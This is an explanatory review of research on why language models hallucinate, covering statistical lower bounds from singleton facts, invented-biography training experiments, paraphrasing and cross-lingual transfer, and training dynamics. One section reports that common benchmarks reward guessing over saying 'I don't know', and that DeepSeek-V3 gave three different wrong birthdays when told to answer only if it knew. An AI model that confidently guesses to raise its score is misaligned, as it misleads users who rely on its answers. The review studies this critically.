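error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, each a question with its answer, and s is the number of singletons divided by N. Examples whose answer is "I don't know" don't count as singletons. Each question has at least w wrong answers, and w is 364 for birthdays. The bound holds with 99% probability for any learning method.

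Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Whether the corrections to this bound are small enough to ignore depends on N. The second term in the formula lowers the bound by only about half a percentage point (2/364), but the third is much larger. The table, calculated from the formula, assumes s = 20% and perfect calibration.

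| Training examples | Sampling correction, in points | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 | none |
| 100,000 | 32.9 | none |
| 1,000,000 | 11.8 | 7.7% |
| 10,000,000 | 4.2 | 15.3% |
| 100,000,000 | 1.5 | 18.0% |

Below about 330,000 examples, the right-hand side is negative, so any error rate satisfies the bound. The 2024 published version has a smaller sampling term (7 points at 10,000 examples), but it gives a weaker bound for birthdays because of its third term. There is one true date for every 364 false ones, so that term is 300/364, or 82 points.

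The 20% is a share of training examples, not of people. Suppose 200,000 people's birthdays appear once each, and another 40,000 people's appear 20 times each. That makes a million examples, so s is 20%, even though 83% of the people are singletons. If only 20% of those 240,000 people were singletons and the rest appeared 20 times each, s would be about 1.2% and the bound would no longer imply any errors.

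The same theorem has an upper bound, which is informative about where the errors fall. Some efficient method produces a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate is at most

s − s/(W + 1) + 13/√N

where W is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays the first two terms come to s × 364/365. That is just what one would get from a model that remembers every birthday it has seen, singletons included, and picks a date at random for everyone else. So the theorem doesn't predict that a model will forget Henrike Osterbaan's birthplace after reading it in one obituary. It predicts errors about the people with no obituary in the data. Whether one exposure is enough to store a fact is a separate question, which only training experiments can answer.

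### What the bound leaves open

The result only partly supports the under-training explanation. It confirms that missing facts lead to errors, and it quantifies them. But it holds for any learning method, however long the training, so extra passes over the same text cannot avoid the errors it predicts. More text from the same source may not help much either. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once, even as the collection grows.

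The bound does not cover facts that follow a pattern. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the statement. Even what people eat for lunch becomes partly predictable if enough of them eat the same lunch every day. The bound also does not cover facts that appear many times. Authors and publishers list most articles in several places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to invent references, although these are among the most notorious hallucinations. They suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause.

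The bound is also weak for models that abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial model that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know", so it never hallucinates. In the birthday example, a model could decline to answer whenever it had not seen the person. It would then abstain where the source gives a date, so its δ would be about 20%, and subtracting that leaves a bound of zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for models straight out of pretraining.

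Miscalibration lowers the lower bound on the hallucination rate, but it doesn't necessarily reduce errors, since a model can be miscalibrated by being too sure of its guesses. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. When all the training data are true, a model that hallucinates must be innovating, and they prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates. A model that doesn't abstain can therefore reliably avoid hallucinating only by keeping to statements it has already seen.

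They also close a gap in the earlier work. The simple bound of Kalai and Vempala relies on two assumptions, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that they have the same expected probability. If one drops the second, the correction becomes

K(n + 1) / (ε · |U|)

where K is the largest possible number of true statements, |U| is the number of unseen statements and ε is the chance of failure one will accept. This grows with the size n of the training data, and the bound is empty once n passes |U|/K − 1. That left some hope that a large enough collection would put an end to hallucination. The new bounds don't contain n at all.

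The argument still depends heavily on the first assumption, that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If so, nobody can infer a new truth from the data, and saying something new is bound to be risky. Real models do infer some things correctly, so we can equate novelty with error only for facts as arbitrary as birthdays.

### Making a model miscalibrated on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how singletons, miscalibration and hallucination vary together. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. Each model was trained on 10,000 film records giving an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They set the share of singletons by copying some records far more often than others before drawing the training sample. They counted a generated record as a hallucination if it was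 not among the true records, for example because it named the wrong director.

As the singleton share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate could stay that far below the singleton share because miscalibration also rose.

They then fine-tuned four small transformers, the kind of network behind modern chatbots, on invented biographies with seven details each. The singleton share ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. With fewer singletons, the models learned faster and hallucinated less.

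In one set of runs, the singleton share was fixed at 27.65% and the T5-Small model was trained normally for two-thirds of the run. A random 5% of the examples were then repeated ten times. Miscalibration rose, and hallucination in freely written biographies fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on questions about a particular detail, such as a named person's birthday, levelled off at about its earlier level, whereas without the repetition it continued to improve slowly.

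The effect depended heavily on the type of model. In both sizes of GPT-2, repeating examples late in training made hallucination worse, and repeating them early reduced it by only 8–10%. In the two T5 models, early repetition left the final rate unchanged. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four models. Most current chatbots use the same type of architecture as GPT-2, so the 40% figure, which comes from the T5 models, is less relevant to them.

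Miao and Kearns think repetition works by concentrating probability on high-confidence statements, which makes the model less likely to generate doubtful ones. That seems right, but the repeated biographies contain no new facts, so the missing mass doesn't change. A model writing freely can lower its error rate by writing about the same few people again and again, and Miao and Kearns warn that repeated facts may turn up too often. When a user asks about Henrike Osterbaan, the model can't lower its error rate by choosing another subject. The model makes fewer errors in free writing by claiming less, which is weak evidence that repeating data makes it better informed.

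### Why guessing survives later training

Later training could teach a pretrained model to decline rather than guess, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can never lower the score. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

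A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a model is right with probability c and loses k points for a wrong answer, its expected score for answering is

c − k(1 − c)

which is above zero only when c is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday is worth making. With a penalty of 3 points, the break-even confidence is 3/4, so the model should decline unless it is at least 75% sure. The same birthday guess would now cost it almost 3 points on average. (Kalai and colleagues pair the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but their own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 breaks even at 67%.)

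Even a small penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. In the 2024 SimpleQA results given earlier, GPT-4o had more correct answers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, GPT-4o scores −22.6 per hundred questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores −7.2.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking guide could still rank an honest refusal below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions of existing tests, to make clear how confident a model should be before it answers. The peer-reviewed version puts this half of the argument in its title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

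The evidence doesn't establish how much of the problem grading explains. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Grading can contribute only through developers, who choose training methods and models partly by their scores. The survey of benchmarks shows what the tests reward, and the arithmetic is beyond dispute, but neither measures how far developers follow the incentive.

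Another objection is that tests with penalties already exist. The Artificial Analysis index described earlier subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which puts the break-even confidence at 50%. Kalai and colleagues reply that a few specialised tests can't outweigh the many prominent ones that reward guessing. This is plausible, but Gemini 4 Argon's very low hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis questions shows that it isn't always true.

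### Errors about facts the model knows

Some mistakes don't involve missing knowledge, which poses a different challenge to the statistical argument. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. In one example, the model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi after being told that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. They counted the wrong choice as a hallucination and asked the models about the relevant facts separately.

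Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate in one setting ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. Many of the errors occurred even though the model had answered the separate questions correctly. On 500 everyday choices, the models made between 18 and 182 mistakes. A typical trap is the choice between walking and driving to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car behind.

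None of this contradicts the singleton bound, because a lower limit leaves room for other causes. Kalai and colleagues list several, including models that fit the task poorly and questions unlike anything in training. But the bound doesn't explain these errors, which would remain even if the missing mass were zero.

Hu and colleagues go further and argue that frequency itself causes errors, because training text links relativity with Einstein so often that the association overrides the word "not". If they are right, these errors increase with exposure, which would be evidence against the under-training explanation. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because it assumes that the rest of the prompt leaves the model's preference between the two candidates unchanged, which is close to assuming the conclusion. A test would have to vary how often each association appears in the training text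 and measure whether errors become more common as the association does.

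## One wording or many: experiments with invented biographies

Researchers can't control how often the web links relativity with Einstein, so those who need that kind of control write the training text themselves. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) did this with biographies of invented people. They knew every sentence in the training data, so they could distinguish a fact a model had never seen from one it had memorised but could not produce. Some of their models were trained on a biography hundreds of times and could complete it almost perfectly, but still got most questions about it wrong.

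### How the experiment works

Allen-Zhu and Li generated 100,000 people with unique names and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and work city. The work city was the location of the employer's headquarters. They drew the other five attributes at random, so a model can't guess where someone was born from their name, as it sometimes can with real people.

Each biography has six sentences, one for each attribute, and each sentence uses one of about fifty templates. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, "spent her early years in Princeton, NJ" and worked at Meta Platforms. In the basic version, each person has a single biography, the attributes always come in the same order, and the name appears only in the first sentence. Llama, Meta's language model, wrote a second, more natural set.

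Allen-Zhu and Li trained their main model, a small one with 124 million weights, from scratch on the biographies alone for about 540 passes. By then it predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time, so it had encoded the facts. They then fine-tuned it on plain questions about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. Fine-tuning taught the model the question-and-answer format, but the facts about the people in the test came only from their biographies.

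An answer counts as correct only if it matches exactly. The fine-tuning examples included no refusals, so the model's failures were wrong answers.

### Memorised facts that no question could extract

With one biography per person, the model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million weights also failed after 1,350 passes, with every fine-tuning setting Allen-Zhu and Li tried. Full fine-tuning gave near-perfect answers about the people in the fine-tuning questions, but the accuracy didn't extend to anyone else.

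Accuracy changed dramatically when they varied the biographies:

| Biographies for each person | Correct answers about people in the test half |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Training length stayed the same, so when the model had five biographies per person, each appeared only about a fifth as often as the single biography had. Extra exposure therefore can't explain the improvement. Putting the same sentences in five different orders helped more than wording them five ways in a fixed order. In a side experiment, translating biographies into French raised accuracy to about 40%.

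This is the clearest evidence for the version of the under-training explanation in which a model fails because it has seen a fact in too few forms. It is equally clear evidence against blaming too little repetition, because hundreds of extra passes over the same sentences barely helped.

### Where the model attaches a fact

To find out why variation helps, Allen-Zhu and Li used a method called probing. They froze the trained models' main layers, fed in biographies, and trained simple classifiers to predict all six attributes from each model's internal state just before each attribute appeared. If a classifier can predict the employer when the model has processed little more than the person's name, the model must have linked the employer to the name.

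With a single biography in the standard order, the classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the word just before the employer, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model seems to have learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996, who studied at MIT, works at Meta". That is enough to complete the biography, but a question gives only the name, so the model lacks the other details it used to find the answer.

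When the language model had been trained on five shuffled wordings, the classifier could identify the employer 99.9% of the time at the first stop, before any attribute had appeared. The sentence before the employer was no longer always the same, so the name was the only reliable clue.

Repeating the full name in every sentence, instead of "she" or "he", had a similar effect. It raised the classifier's accuracy for the employer at the first stop to just over 50% with a single biography and 98% with five wordings in the standard order. Without the repeated names, accuracy with those five wordings was 45% for the birth city, 42% for the field of study and 5.5% for the employer, which comes fifth.

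Allen-Zhu and Li then gave the models only a name. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the attributes from the name closely matched the model's accuracy at answering questions after fine-tuning. This is a correlation, but the way they varied the text makes a causal link plausible. In another version, they grouped the six sentences into three pairs and shuffled only the pairs, so the birth date always came before the birth city. The model still relied heavily on the date to predict the city.

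A model that fills in blanks did well on birth dates and fields of study but struggled with most other attributes, even though it can use the words on both sides of a blank. For a two-part answer such as "Bellevue, WA", the model can predict one part from the other, so it has less need to link either to the person.

### Learning from other people's biographies

Varied wording of every fact is not essential. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on the biographies together with questions about half the people, instead of saving the questions for fine-tuning. With only one biography per person, these models correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half when the biographies came from templates and 77.7% when Llama wrote them. The models first learned the answers to the training questions, then connected those answers to the biographies, and only later could answer questions about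 everyone else.

This result came from training text that was 80% questions. Smaller shares worked less well, especially when the biographies had little variation. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend adding question-and-answer text during pretraining, but a developer could hardly match that proportion. They note that only 2% of Llama's training text came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

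Varied biographies of some people also improved the model's accuracy on others. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five shuffled biographies each and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and from 10.0% to 76.3% in the Llama-written set. General English from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, and the benefit was smaller when the celebrities' biographies had a different format.

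Henrike Osterbaan has only one obituary, but if the training text also contains many varied biographies of other scientists, the model may learn from them to attach biographical facts to names, and may then do the same with hers. However, the model in this experiment read the biographies of people who had only one many times, so we can't tell from the result whether one reading would be enough.

It also means that the 9.7% figure is weak evidence about commercial models, which train on plenty of varied biographies and many pages of questions and answers. A milder failure is more likely in those models, which would fit the finding described earlier that strong models encode nearly all the Wikipedia facts in a test but can't always recall them.

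### Copies and paraphrases in an ordinary pretraining run

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested the effect of varied wording on models already trained on a great deal of ordinary text. They continued pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, with a few invented passages added to the data, such as one about a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 training steps apart, and others appeared in ten different paraphrases.

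The researchers didn't ask questions. They measured the probability that the model gave to the right ending of a sentence, which was either copied from the passage, reworded, or based on several sentences combined. Each exposure raised this probability at once, and it then fell again. The share of the gain that remained followed a simple rule:

fall in the share retained ≈ a · log(t₂ / t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are two numbers of training steps since the probability last peaked, and a larger a means faster forgetting.

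Identical copies produced the larger immediate gain, even on reworded sentences, but the model forgot them faster. After 2,000 steps, copies and paraphrases had reached similar levels. On reworded sentences, the forgetting rate a was 0.24 for copies and 0.20 for paraphrases in the least-trained 7-billion-weight model. In the most-trained one, it was 0.21 for both, and the model forgot paraphrased passages slightly faster than copies on endings that combined several sentences (0.19 against 0.16).

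Paraphrasing had at most a small advantage here, while in the biography experiments it turned failure into success. One likely reason is that OLMo had already been trained on at least 170 billion tokens of varied text, which could have helped it in the way the celebrity biographies helped the small model. The tests also differed, since completing a reworded sentence gives the model more of the original context than answering a bare question does.

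Chang and colleagues used the forgetting curve to suggest why models fail on rare facts. If the gap between two mentions of a fact is long enough, the model loses everything it gained from the first before it sees the second, so it never learns the fact, however long training lasts. They extrapolated the length of that gap from passages added over a short stretch of training. Larger models gained more from each exposure, and larger training batches slowed forgetting, but models further into pretraining were no better at picking up a new fact.

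### Variety slows learning before it helps

More variety isn't always better. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, trained very small networks on artificial sequences that mixed meaningless filler tokens with 100 "facts", each a pair of tokens that belong together. The sequences used ten kinds of context, which could differ in the filler's pattern, the pair's position, or both. During training, each fact appeared in one to nine of these contexts. The study then tested whether the network could complete the pair in a context where it had never seen that fact.

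All the networks eventually learned every fact in the contexts they had trained on, but those with more contexts per fact usually took longer. After a short training run, networks with a middle level of variety recalled facts best in new contexts, but with longer training the high-variety networks overtook the others. In some set-ups, networks trained on very few contexts per fact never learned to recall the facts in new contexts, however long they trained.

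Behnia and colleagues traced this failure to the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and the unembedding layer, which turns the network's final numbers into probabilities for the next token. The researchers replaced these layers with ones from a network trained on varied text, then trained the rest on low-variety text. Recall in new contexts improved when they replaced both layers, but not when they replaced only one.

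A network of the same size can therefore represent the facts in a usable way, but training on uniform text doesn't teach it to. This fits the biography results, where neither a larger model nor more passes solved the problem. But these networks had four layers and a filler vocabulary of three tokens, so the experiment doesn't show what level of variety would be best for real text.

### Facts that stay in one language

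Even a great deal of variety may not help if it is all in another language. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They wrote many different documents about each fact in each language and added them to the training text of bilingual models. A fact could appear 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then asked multiple-choice questions and fitted this equation:

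accuracy in language A = α + β_A · N_A + β_B · N_B

N_A and N_B count how many times the fact appeared in languages A and B. The ratio β_B/β_A measures how much an exposure in language B helps the model answer questions in language A, relative to an exposure in A.

In a model with 360 million weights, the ratio for English and Arabic was 0.9%, averaged over both directions. At that rate, a thousand varied documents in one language are worth about nine in the other. The ratio was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for English and Arabic in a model with 7 billion weights.

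Languages differ in many ways, so the researchers also created two "languages" that were both English. The second used a separate set of token numbers, so the model had no sign that the two versions of a word were the same. The ratio was about zero in both sizes of model. Separate tokens were therefore enough to prevent facts from transferring between the two, even with identical grammar and word order.

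Replacing each Arabic word with an English dictionary equivalent, while keeping Arabic word order, raised the ratio to 12.6%. The same method gave 23.3% for Russian. The Arabic figure fell to 3.0% with a scrambled dictionary, so sharing tokens helps only if they mean the same thing. Even with a proper dictionary, a foreign-language document lost most of its value.

A difference in script may reconcile this with the French biographies that helped in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. French uses the same alphabet as English, so a name like Anya Briar Forger and an employer like Meta Platforms would normally look the same in both languages, whereas Arabic and Russian write names in different scripts. The French translation may therefore have worked as one more wording around the same tokens.

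The ratios are approximate. Accuracy rises quickly with the first documents and more slowly after that, so a straight line fits only roughly, and Gaber and colleagues acknowledge that having only 2,048 facts adds noise. Their models are also much smaller than today's leading chatbots. Still, the result limits the under-training explanation as people usually state it, because a fact can be common in the training data as a whole but rare in the language of the question.

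### Rewritten text in a production model

Some developers now rewrite factual text before training on it. The Alice AI team at the Russian company Yandex tested ways of using such text in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model with 80 billion weights. Following Allen-Zhu and Li, the team took encyclopedia pages that contained the answers to a factual test and compared ways of using them in short training runs.

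Repeating the original pages gave a score of 59.5%. Using only rewritten versions raised this by 2.3 points, and using only question-and-answer pairs raised it by 0.1. The best mixture combined all three and raised it by 6.9 points. These gains are useful but far smaller than those in the biography experiments. A model already trained on much of the web will have seen many of these facts elsewhere in different wording.

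Several of the rewriting methods stopped helping when the team combined them or used them on a larger scale. When the team added the rewritten pages to a much bigger collection of text, longer training runs didn't bring the expected gains and sometimes scored lower than short ones. The team attributed this to each useful fact making up a smaller share of the training text, and more passes over the data didn't solve the problem.

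The team then rewrote about 30% of its factual web pages. In a short training run, this raised the score on HardMultiQA, a Russian-language test of factual knowledge, by about 3 points. A longer run gained about 5 points, but it also included every other improvement to the training text, such as more web pages and better filters. The team credits both the rewriting and the better collection of pages, but its figures don't separate their effects.

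Question-and-answer text also had side effects. The team had added pairs from a search system, including one that answered an ambiguous Russian question about crows laying eggs with the number of eggs. When the team used similar wording to ask how long crows incubate their eggs, the model gave the number of eggs. Repeated answer formats caused another problem, because many answers about people's ages also gave birth and death dates. If the team showed the model one example answer containing a birth year and asked how old a dead writer had been, the model gave a birth year instead of an age. After the team reworded the question-and-answer data too, both problems disappeared in the examples it tested. Developers who follow the advice to put questions into pretraining may need to vary those as well.

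### How much variation is enough?

These experiments don't establish a single number of wordings that is enough. Five shuffled biographies per invented person were sufficient, and with two, a classifier could identify the employer 93% of the time at the first stop. But each question was about one attribute in a fixed form, and the model had been trained on the biographies hundreds of times. The work of Behnia and colleagues suggests that with fewer passes, more variety could even delay learning.

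In *PASTA*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) used much more rewritten text, and the model still made errors. They taught an existing model the contents of 128 Japanese news articles, using 200 paraphrases and 50 question-and-answer pairs for each article in every round of training. They also used preference tuning, treating the model's own answers as the ones to reject. Accuracy rose from 2% to as much as 82% over seven rounds. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs alone reached no more than 19% on new questions in the first five rounds.

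The comparison changes several things at once, so it can't show how much the paraphrases contributed. The new questions also came from the same short articles as the training questions, and with 50 questions per article in each round, many must have been close to ones the model had trained on. The 82% therefore probably overstates how well the model could use the articles' contents.

The number of versions seems to matter less than whether they break up the patterns the model would otherwise rely on. Changing a few words in a biography leaves the facts in the same order, so the model can still predict the employer from the university. A useful set of rewrites would move each fact to different positions, put different facts before it, repeat the person's name, and include the languages people will ask in.

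### Rewording and real sources

Rewriting is also limited to facts that the developer already has. To measure how often this was the problem, the Yandex team used web search to find pages that helped answer a set of test questions, then looked for those pages in its training data. The raw collection of text lacked 41% of the pages, and the team's filters had removed another 24%. Only 35% were in the final training text, where rewriting could have helped.

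When a page is in the training data, rewording it can replace some of the variety that comes from having many sources. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the model doing the rewording doesn't need to know the facts, because it only has to restate them. But the model can introduce mistakes. The Yandex team had to check the legal citations in its generated text and remove incorrect ones.

Rewording can't correct a mistake in the original. If Henrike Osterbaan's obituary gave the wrong birthplace, every paraphrase would repeat it, but an independent source, such as her university's staff records, might contradict it.

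## How much training it takes to stop errors about facts already seen

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models on each invented biography hundreds of times, but developers of large models usually go through their training text only once or a few times. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind needed at least 20 passes over the training data and a model about ten times the usual size to bring errors about facts in that data down to around 5%.

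### Training on nothing but facts

Google's Knowledge Graph is a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the subject might be an album and the object one of its tracks. Hron and colleagues turned these facts into short strings, with a marker before each part, and trained models from scratch on the strings alone. They then gave each model a subject and a relation and had it complete the object. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the training data didn't list that object for the given subject and relation.

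This design avoids most of the measurement problems described earlier. The researchers had the whole training set, so they could check every answer against it. Each fact also appeared once per pass, always in the same form, so the number of passes equaled the number of exposures.

The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion weights, which is small by today's standards. The smallest data set held 1% of the graph, about 6.5 million facts, and training ran for up to 200 passes over it. Training ran for up to 20 passes over a set with ten times as many facts, and for no more than two over the full set of about 556 million.

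### Twenty passes, and still some errors

Larger models and longer training produced fewer errors about facts already seen. At any size, a model needed at least 20 passes through the training data to approach its lowest error rate. The largest model, after the longest training on the smallest dataset, still gave wrong answers about 5% of the time. It had nearly 250 weights for every fact, so limited capacity is unlikely to be the main cause of these errors.

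Much of that 5% came from how the model picks tokens. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token with the probability it has assigned to it, so it sometimes picks an unlikely one. At 0, it always picks the most probable token. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the error rate to about 1.5%, which suggests that the model's most probable choice would have been right in roughly 70% of the errors.

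With the same model size and the same number of passes over the data, models trained on ten times as many facts had a higher error rate on the facts they had seen. But training on more ordinary text usually makes a model better. Hron and colleagues think this is because ordinary text repeats facts and phrases, so new pages reinforce old ones. In their data, each fact had little in common with the rest, so the model had to memorise it separately.

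More training data can therefore reduce errors if it repeats the same facts more often, or increase them if it adds more facts with the same number of exposures. The under-training explanation attributes errors to too few exposures, which a developer may not fix by collecting more text.

### What the extra passes cost

The researchers also kept some subjects out of training. No model's error rate on these unseen facts was below 50%. Many of the facts, such as birth dates and the names of an album's tracks, can't be worked out from anything else. But the best models got nearly half right, so a good share of the graph must be predictable from general patterns.

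After enough passes, errors about unseen facts began to rise again, most clearly at temperature 0. The passes that helped the models memorise seen facts also made them worse at inferring unseen ones, a form of overfitting. A developer can't avoid this trade-off just by repeating documents, because earlier research that Hron and colleagues cite found that excessive repetition also harms models.

Lower temperatures gave higher precision but lower coverage. Many relations have several valid objects; a scientific paper, for example, can have several authors. The team drew 16 answers to each question and measured coverage as the share of valid objects that appeared at least once. At temperature 0, all 16 answers are the same, so if a paper has four authors, the model can name at most one of them. Some of the drop from 5% to 1.5% therefore comes from the model making fewer distinct claims.

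Hron and colleagues also trained detectors, which are classifiers that judge whether an answer is a hallucination, and report that larger models' errors are harder to detect. This would be a worrying side effect of better training, but the evidence is weaker than it appears because their measure, the area under a precision-recall curve, depends on how common errors are. The paper treats it as independent of the error rate. A detector that flagged answers at random would score about 0.5 on a model that is wrong half the time and about 0.05 on one that is wrong 5% of the time. Some of the decline in detection scores would therefore appear even if every error were equally easy to detect.

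### A long stretch without visible progress

These models saw every fact in a single form, but Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed training step by step on invented biographies whose wording kept changing. They tested whether a model could complete a person's details in sentences it had never seen used for that person. In the standard set-up, a model with 44 million weights trained on 64,000 people. Based on the number of training steps, it saw about 32 biographies per person.

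The model learned in three phases. In the first, which was very short, it learned which answers were possible for each kind of detail. In the second, its score stayed flat, at the level it could reach by using only how common each answer was overall. With 800 possible birth cities, that means giving each city a probability of about 1/800 for every person. In the third, the model began to link people with their own details.

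The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears, so it seems each person must appear a roughly fixed number of times before this kind of learning starts. Larger models, with up to 400 million weights, went through the same phases.

The model was changing even while its score was flat. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. At first, to predict a birth city, this model drew mostly on words such as "native of" and hardly at all on the name. During the plateau it drew more and more on the name.

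To test whether this mattered, the researchers restarted training from scratch but supplied the attention patterns of a model saved at different points in training. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. With patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps, it learned more slowly than with patterns from an untrained model. A model whose training stopped during the plateau would have been trained on facts about everyone but could recall almost none of them.

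### When some people appear more often than others

Real text mentions some people far more than others, so Zucchet and colleagues varied this too. They made the frequency of the i-th person proportional to

i^(−α)

where α = 0 gives everyone equal exposure and larger values favour the people at the top of the list. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, probably because the frequent people helped the model in the way the celebrities did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. But the rare people get fewer biographies, so it takes longer to learn their details. Very uneven data lengthened the plateau again, probably because the model overfitted to a few people.

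In one run with 128,000 people, 8,000 appeared eight times as often as the rest. That comes to about 89 biographies for each person in the frequent group and 11 for each of the others. By the end, the model confidently gave the right details for the frequent group but got only about half right for the others. When the researchers continued training on the less frequent group alone, accuracy on that group rose to almost 70%.

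The same model was trained on both groups, which differed only in how often they appeared, so the difference in accuracy must come from exposure. The studies of real facts could not show this. The result also shows that 11 varied biographies were too few to learn many of the facts from, at least for a model this small.

The order of the data also matters. With 128,000 people and a fixed number of training steps, a model trained first on a subset of the people and then on everyone reached 94.9% accuracy. Spending all the steps on only 83,000 people would have taught the model the details of about 63% of the full group. These are single runs, so the exact figures could shift, but the gap is large. Since a model can learn very different amounts in the same number of steps, "enough training" is hard to define by step count alone.

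### Confident errors about people the model has never seen

Zucchet and colleagues also tested their model on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. During the plateau, the model spread its probability over the possible answers, which is the best it could do. Soon after it began to learn about individuals in the training data, it started giving specific wrong details about the unseen people with too much confidence. Its loss on them rose above that of a model that predicts only from how common each answer is.

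This change hardly affects the number of wrong answers. A model on the plateau would also be wrong nearly every time if it had to name a birth city for someone it had not seen in training. Further training made the model more sure of its answers. More training therefore makes hallucination about these people worse if the term means an overconfident claim, but makes little difference if it means a wrong answer.

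The model was still less confident about strangers than about people it had seen. A developer could use that gap to make a model decline to answer more often when it has no information, although the researchers did not test how well this would work. They suggest that the gap may narrow as a model stores facts about more people, because names would then be harder to tell apart.

These results are compatible with Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining should leave a model well calibrated, because that argument applies only to text from the same source as the training data. The 16,000 strangers never appear in that source, so nothing in training penalises overconfidence about them.

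### From repetition to fabrication

The developers of Pythia, a family of open models, published checkpoints, which are copies saved throughout training, so the same model can be tested at different stages. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) uses these checkpoints to study what a model writes when it runs out of knowledge. Its main test has 95 questions with short lists of correct answers, such as the colours of the Olympic rings, but each prompt asks for 25 items. Each item is classed as correct, repeated or hallucinated, meaning new but false.

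After 2–4 billion tokens of training, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights mostly repeated itself. With more training, it repeated itself less and gave more correct answers, but also more made-up ones. OLMo, another open model family, showed a similar trend. Larger models also made up more than smaller ones. When asked to list the works of artists who don't exist, Pythia models with under a billion weights filled about 15% of the list with made-up works, and larger ones filled over 30%. None of them declined to answer.

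The same three kinds of output tend to appear in order within a single answer. For example, one list of planets begins with the eight real ones, continues with Pluto and several asteroids, and then repeats the asteroids.

Asking for 25 colours forces a model to go wrong, so Ivgi and colleagues removed the number from the prompt. The average number of repeated items still fell from 16.4 in smaller Pythia models to 9.7 in larger ones, and the number of invented items rose from 2.9 to 6.2, so the trend doesn't depend on the forced length.

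Correct answers increased with training too, so these counts don't mean that the models became less accurate. The method also favours early checkpoints, because it counts a false item as a hallucination only the first time it appears. If a model writes the same wrong name 20 times, that counts as one hallucination and 19 repetitions. Readers can recognise repetition as a failure more easily than a made-up list of comic books, which looks like an answer.

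*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this order, though it did not measure hallucination. In four model families with 410 million to 13 billion weights, copying was the first skill to appear during training. Simple world knowledge, tested with questions such as the capital of a country, came later. A model that has learned to copy but knows few facts can do little except repeat text.

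Other checkpoint results are less orderly. *Hallucination Detox* (Mohammadzadeh, Guerra and colleagues, 2024) tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights at 20 evenly spaced points in training. Their hallucination scores went up and down until the end, and the best score for exact answers to questions came before the final checkpoint. Size made almost no difference to how often a model contradicted itself.

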